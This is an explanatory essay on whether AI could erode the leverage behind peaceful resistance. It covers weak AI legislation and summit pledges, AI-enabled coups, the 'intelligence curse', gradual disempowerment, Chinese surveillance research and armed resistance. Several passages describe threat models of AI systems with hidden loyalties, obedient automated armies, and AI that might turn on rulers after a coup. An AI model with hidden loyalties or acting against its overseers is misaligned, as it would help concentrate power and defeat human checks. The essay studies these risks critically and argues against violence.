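AI may change faster than Congress can act. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which the Democrats will not have on their own, and Trump's veto can stop any bill that lacks overwhelming support. An industry group needs to stop a bill at only one of these stages. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that pressure to produce results will divide them further. Many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

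Congress can still do some things without the president's signature. From January 2027, Democratic committee leaders can summon executives and demand documents about internal models. They have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of discovering them. They can also attach AI rules to bills that Congress can hardly avoid passing. The annual defence bill, for example, would be a natural place for limits on military AI. The states can move sooner. Their legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026.

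International promises have been weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most serious risks within limits they set themselves. No government could punish a company that broke this promise. At the next summit, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows how easily a company can change a voluntary policy when its rivals keep developing AI.

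Weak pledges can still come before strong ones. The voluntary pause in nuclear testing collapsed, but the test-ban treaty followed two years later. A treaty on AI would be harder to enforce than the test ban, because nobody can yet tell from abroad whom a secret AI system obeys. Opponents of concentrated power can make some progress without a treaty, because a country can inspect its own companies and limit its own army. But they would have to persuade a government to give up powers it might want to use.

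## Does AI remove the leverage that peaceful resistance needs?

Peaceful resistance works mainly because rulers need other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to sign, and workers can stay at home. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would have little reason to care whether they refused. This is the hardest objection to answer for those who rely on peaceful means, because it is consistent with all the evidence that civil resistance has worked in the past. 80,000 Hours thinks that fully automating the economy and the army would make both strikes and uprisings useless.

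### Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers

People who want to seize a government need some soldiers to act and most of the others to stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their study of AI-enabled coups that an obedient automated army or AI systems with hidden loyalties could remove this need. They argue that exclusive access to the most capable AI could do the same, since a small group could use it to plan, persuade and hack. 80,000 Hours adds that a company or country far ahead in hacking might disable many military systems at once, or use them in a coup. Mature democracies have had almost no coups, but that record comes from a time when every coup needed human soldiers.

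Soldiers may keep their leverage longer than office workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about an economy that no longer needs people, Drago and Laine (2025) expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work. They predict that large companies will first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off existing ones, and then replace managers, until a few executives direct a workforce of AI systems. Government ministries could replace their staff in the same way. Civil servants who run elections or keep tax records can delay an illegal order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. A government that replaced them with AI to save money would remove this check, even if nobody was planning a coup.

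A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If AI can do the work, the work continues and the employer saves the wages. Customers' preference for human workers may not protect those workers either. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would want a human teacher for their children, but argue that a state with no need for educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools. Workers whom AI could not yet replace might gain leverage for a while because more of the economy would depend on them, but there would be fewer of them.

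Governments also need people to pay taxes, which gives them a reason to invest in those people. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies that earn their money from AI no longer gain anything by doing so, and they call this the *intelligence curse*. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest checking for the curse by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share was 11.5 per cent in the average country in the OECD, most of whose members are rich democracies. If it climbed towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on ordinary taxpayers.

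Oil states show how differently people can fare once a ruler doesn't need their taxes. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as institutions hand more and more work to AI. This can happen without anyone seizing power, so its opponents would have no dictator to overthrow. Even undemocratic governments now have to take some account of their people, but this pressure weakens as AI takes over the work. The losses can also reinforce each other, because people with less economic power have less influence over politics and culture.

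*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause a financial crash or a political crisis that slowed AI down, and voters would probably object long before they had lost everything. But a slow decline might never produce a single event shocking enough to bring millions of people into the streets.

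### From a hundred people to ten

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that a coup needs the active help of *n* people, that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is:

0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

The plotters' chance of success is about 60 per cent if they need ten people and about 0.6 per cent if they need a hundred. If AI did the work of 90 of the hundred, their chance would rise about a hundredfold, even though the remaining ten were no more willing to take part.

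Assuming that people decide independently makes human refusal look more reliable than it is, because people in the same army hear the same speeches and legal advice. Suppose a president's lawyers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a convincing excuse for the coup. If they find one, nobody refuses. If they don't, each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5 per cent, but the chance that all hundred people obey is now about 50 per cent, because half the time they all believe the same excuse. With ten people it is about 67 per cent. Replacing 90 people with AI would still help the plotters, but far less than in the first calculation.

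Other details of real coups also change the result. Plotters choose people they trust and keep the rest away, so the people they ask are less likely to refuse than the average soldier. Plotters can often replace one person who refuses, unless that person warns others in time. But refusal can also spread, as it seems to have done among the police in Belgrade in 2000.

Copies of an AI system would be even less independent of one another than soldiers are. A thousand copies of one model would probably respond to the same order in much the same way, so adding copies would barely raise the chance of a refusal. The whole force would obey the plotters if the model did, and would refuse if its developers had successfully trained it to refuse illegal orders. Much would therefore depend on the few people who trained the model and on whoever checked their work.

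### Facial recognition and protest in China

Researchers have tested whether AI helps a government control protest, though nobody can yet study an automated coup. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million Chinese government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial-recognition companies. They matched these to 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands, and threats (of a boycott, for example).

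Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, rose by one standard deviation, the number of security contracts for AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

It was harder to test whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police bought it where unrest was most likely. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, as Wasow had done for the American riots of 1968. They started with 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical program to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the weather associated with unrest led to less of it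 in prefectures where security agencies already owned more AI.

One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Beraja and colleagues also found that AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

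The evidence has limits. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was within people's control, and a police force that buys a lot of it may also be stricter in ways the data miss. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The list of unrest came from news reports in a country with censorship, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The researchers do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In November 2022, after their data end, surveillance did not stop people in many Chinese cities from gathering to protest against Covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, though their cost and the spread of the virus had also made them hard to keep.

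A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. Human officers still made the arrests, but having fewer of them on the street could weaken protesters' leverage, because fewer might recognise a relative in the crowd and refuse to act.

The purchases also helped spread the technology, so protest in one Chinese city may have helped pay for surveillance in another country. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than would otherwise have been expected, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

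### Acting before the leverage is gone

If people are going to lose their leverage, they should use it while they still have it. This *closing-window argument* holds only if the leverage would be hard to win back and people can do something now that would outlast their leverage. The first condition is plausible, since a regime that no longer needed its people could also stop them from organising. People are most likely to achieve something lasting through institutions.

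Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. This fits the view that Norway stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Countries that build strong courts, parliaments and watchdogs before AI supplies most of their revenue might stay democratic too. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because oil never replaced Norway's soldiers or civil servants, as AI might.

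Early action may also be easier politically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. As long as nobody knows who will end up ahead, all rivals have a reason to accept limits that the winner would later reject. Governments also need time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Legislators writing their first rules for military AI at that speed would probably make serious mistakes.

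Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, has applied the same reasoning to the systems that companies use internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that companies have growing reasons to keep their best models for themselves, because AI that speeds up research helps a leading company extend its lead. They also warn that governments may not have long to require disclosure. Regulators might be able to use existing law, since Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

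The claim that AI will soon make both strikes and guns useless implies that peaceful leverage still exists today, which makes it harder to justify violence as necessary. Some people might still argue that this is the last chance for an attack to work, but a deadline would not make an attack more effective, because rivals and successors would still carry on the work.

The finding that Chinese police bought more AI after unrest is another reason for caution, because an attack could persuade a government or company to automate its security sooner and give it an excuse the public would accept. Peaceful protest carries some of the same risk, since the study counted peaceful and violent unrest together. But a peaceful movement can also win over officers and voters who might oppose the purchases, which is much harder after an attack.

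Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will remove the leverage that peaceful resistance needs. Someone who believes that a deadline is near can use it to justify almost anything, and can keep moving the date. The harm from getting the date wrong also depends on what people do because of it. If campaigners win an audit law ten years before anyone needs it, companies will pay for some unnecessary inspections and a legislature can amend the law, but nobody can undo the killing of an engineer over a deadline that turns out to be wrong.

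### Would an armed population do better?

Some people hope that private weapons could protect the public once peaceful resistance has lost its leverage. The idea has a long history, especially in the United States, where future president James Madison estimated in 1788 that a federal army of at most 30,000 men would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. This is an argument for owning weapons lawfully and using them against a tyrant, and a person can accept it while condemning every attack on an AI company.

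The most convincing version of the argument is that armed citizens can make a country harder to control, even if they can't defeat an army in battle. A ruler who could hold an unarmed city with a few hundred police officers might need thousands of soldiers to hold an armed one, and each of those soldiers is another person who might refuse orders. Guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan also outlasted far stronger armies.

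Oman gives the argument some further support. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, expect oil-rich rulers to share very little unless they see a threat to their survival. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south, and he built schools and clinics while fighting the rebels. Fear of revolt may therefore have led him to provide services that ordinary Omanis could not have secured as taxpayers. Drago and Laine also cite a history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that every large fall in inequality followed total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. This is a reason to doubt that governments will share wealth by choice, but it hardly justifies seeking such disasters, which killed enormous numbers of people.

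Automation would undermine most of this. A government that sends more machines into an armed city doesn't add people who might refuse orders. Guerrillas often win because the other side grows tired of losing its soldiers, but losing machines would only cost a government money. Surveillance would also threaten fighters more than marchers, because a small armed group depends on secrecy while a peaceful crowd can rely on its size. The rebels in Oman frightened the sultan partly because human soldiers were struggling to contain them. A ruler with a reliable automated army would have less to fear and less reason to build clinics.

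Cheap drones could help rebels as well as governments. Drago and Laine think it possible that revolutionaries could use them to beat existing armies, but they doubt this would be a good kind of challenge to the people in power. The victors would then own an automated force and might need the public no more than the old rulers did.

Armies would probably use both people and machines for a long period. Armed resistance might have some effect then, but so might strikes and desertion, and soldiers under fire have a strong reason to stay with their unit. Armed citizens could also support the ruler, as private militias have often done. Weapons offer no protection against a slow shift in who pays taxes, or against AI advisers that mislead the public, because there would be no battle to fight. An armed population might deter some rulers in a partly automated country, but it would be a poor substitute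 for preventing anyone from having sole control of an automated army.

### Why people may keep some leverage

AI may not concentrate power as much as these arguments suggest. Competition between companies and resistance from people who hold power today could limit it. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems, adds that the gains from using AI to improve AI might be small, so that no developer gets far ahead. It also suggests that would-be dictators might distrust their own AI, since a system that seemed obedient could turn on them after a coup.

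AI may also be able to do a job long before it replaces the people who do it. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every human task by 2047, but of fully automating every occupation only by 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then, so both dates may be too late, but the gap between them shows that researchers expected employers to take a long time to put AI's abilities to use. Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions, cost and sceptical managers could cause delay. During that time, workers could bargain over how employers and governments introduce AI, and over who controls it.

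People's votes count equally whether or not they are useful to an employer, so a majority with no jobs could still elect a government that taxed AI companies and shared the money. Drago and Laine count votes as one of the reasons that powerful organisations care about ordinary people. But a government with no economic need for its citizens might ignore an election, and they would have little left with which to enforce the result. Elections could therefore protect people as long as someone with the power to enforce the result, human or machine, was bound to respect it.

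AI systems that refuse illegal orders could protect against coups. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI will make coups easier overall. With AI, fewer people have to go along with an order, but code can set firmer limits on what an army may do than custom can. A well-designed machine might also withstand the threats, tiredness or loyalty to friends that could make a soldier give in. But the protection would disappear if one president or executive could retrain the systems alone.

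Such systems would probably protect peaceful protesters better than armed ones. A machine could refuse to fire on an unarmed crowd, but most legal systems allow police and soldiers to fire back at people who shoot at them. If rebels attacked first, a machine that followed the law might fight for the regime, at least until a court or parliament had declared the regime illegal. Protesters would then have a new reason to stay non-violent, because violence could give the machines legal grounds to use force against them.

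Movements can use AI too, as they have used earlier technology. Beraja and colleagues cite studies finding that social media supported protest movements in a wide range of countries. A small group could use AI to translate its material, check official claims, sort evidence of abuses or prepare legal documents, tasks that once needed a large staff. This might help with the lack of lasting organisation that Chenoweth blamed for some recent defeats.

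AI could also make that weakness worse. A strike fund needs members who trust each other enough to give up their wages, and software cannot create that trust. If anyone can generate thousands of convincing letters, legislators may stop treating letters as a sign of public feeling, and real crowds would become more valuable as evidence. Governments and companies will usually have better AI than the people protesting against them. A movement that relied on one company's model would also be trusting that company not to watch it, mislead it or cut it off, which is a serious weakness if the movement is protesting against that company. Models that run on a movement's own computers avoid some of these problems, even if they are less capable.
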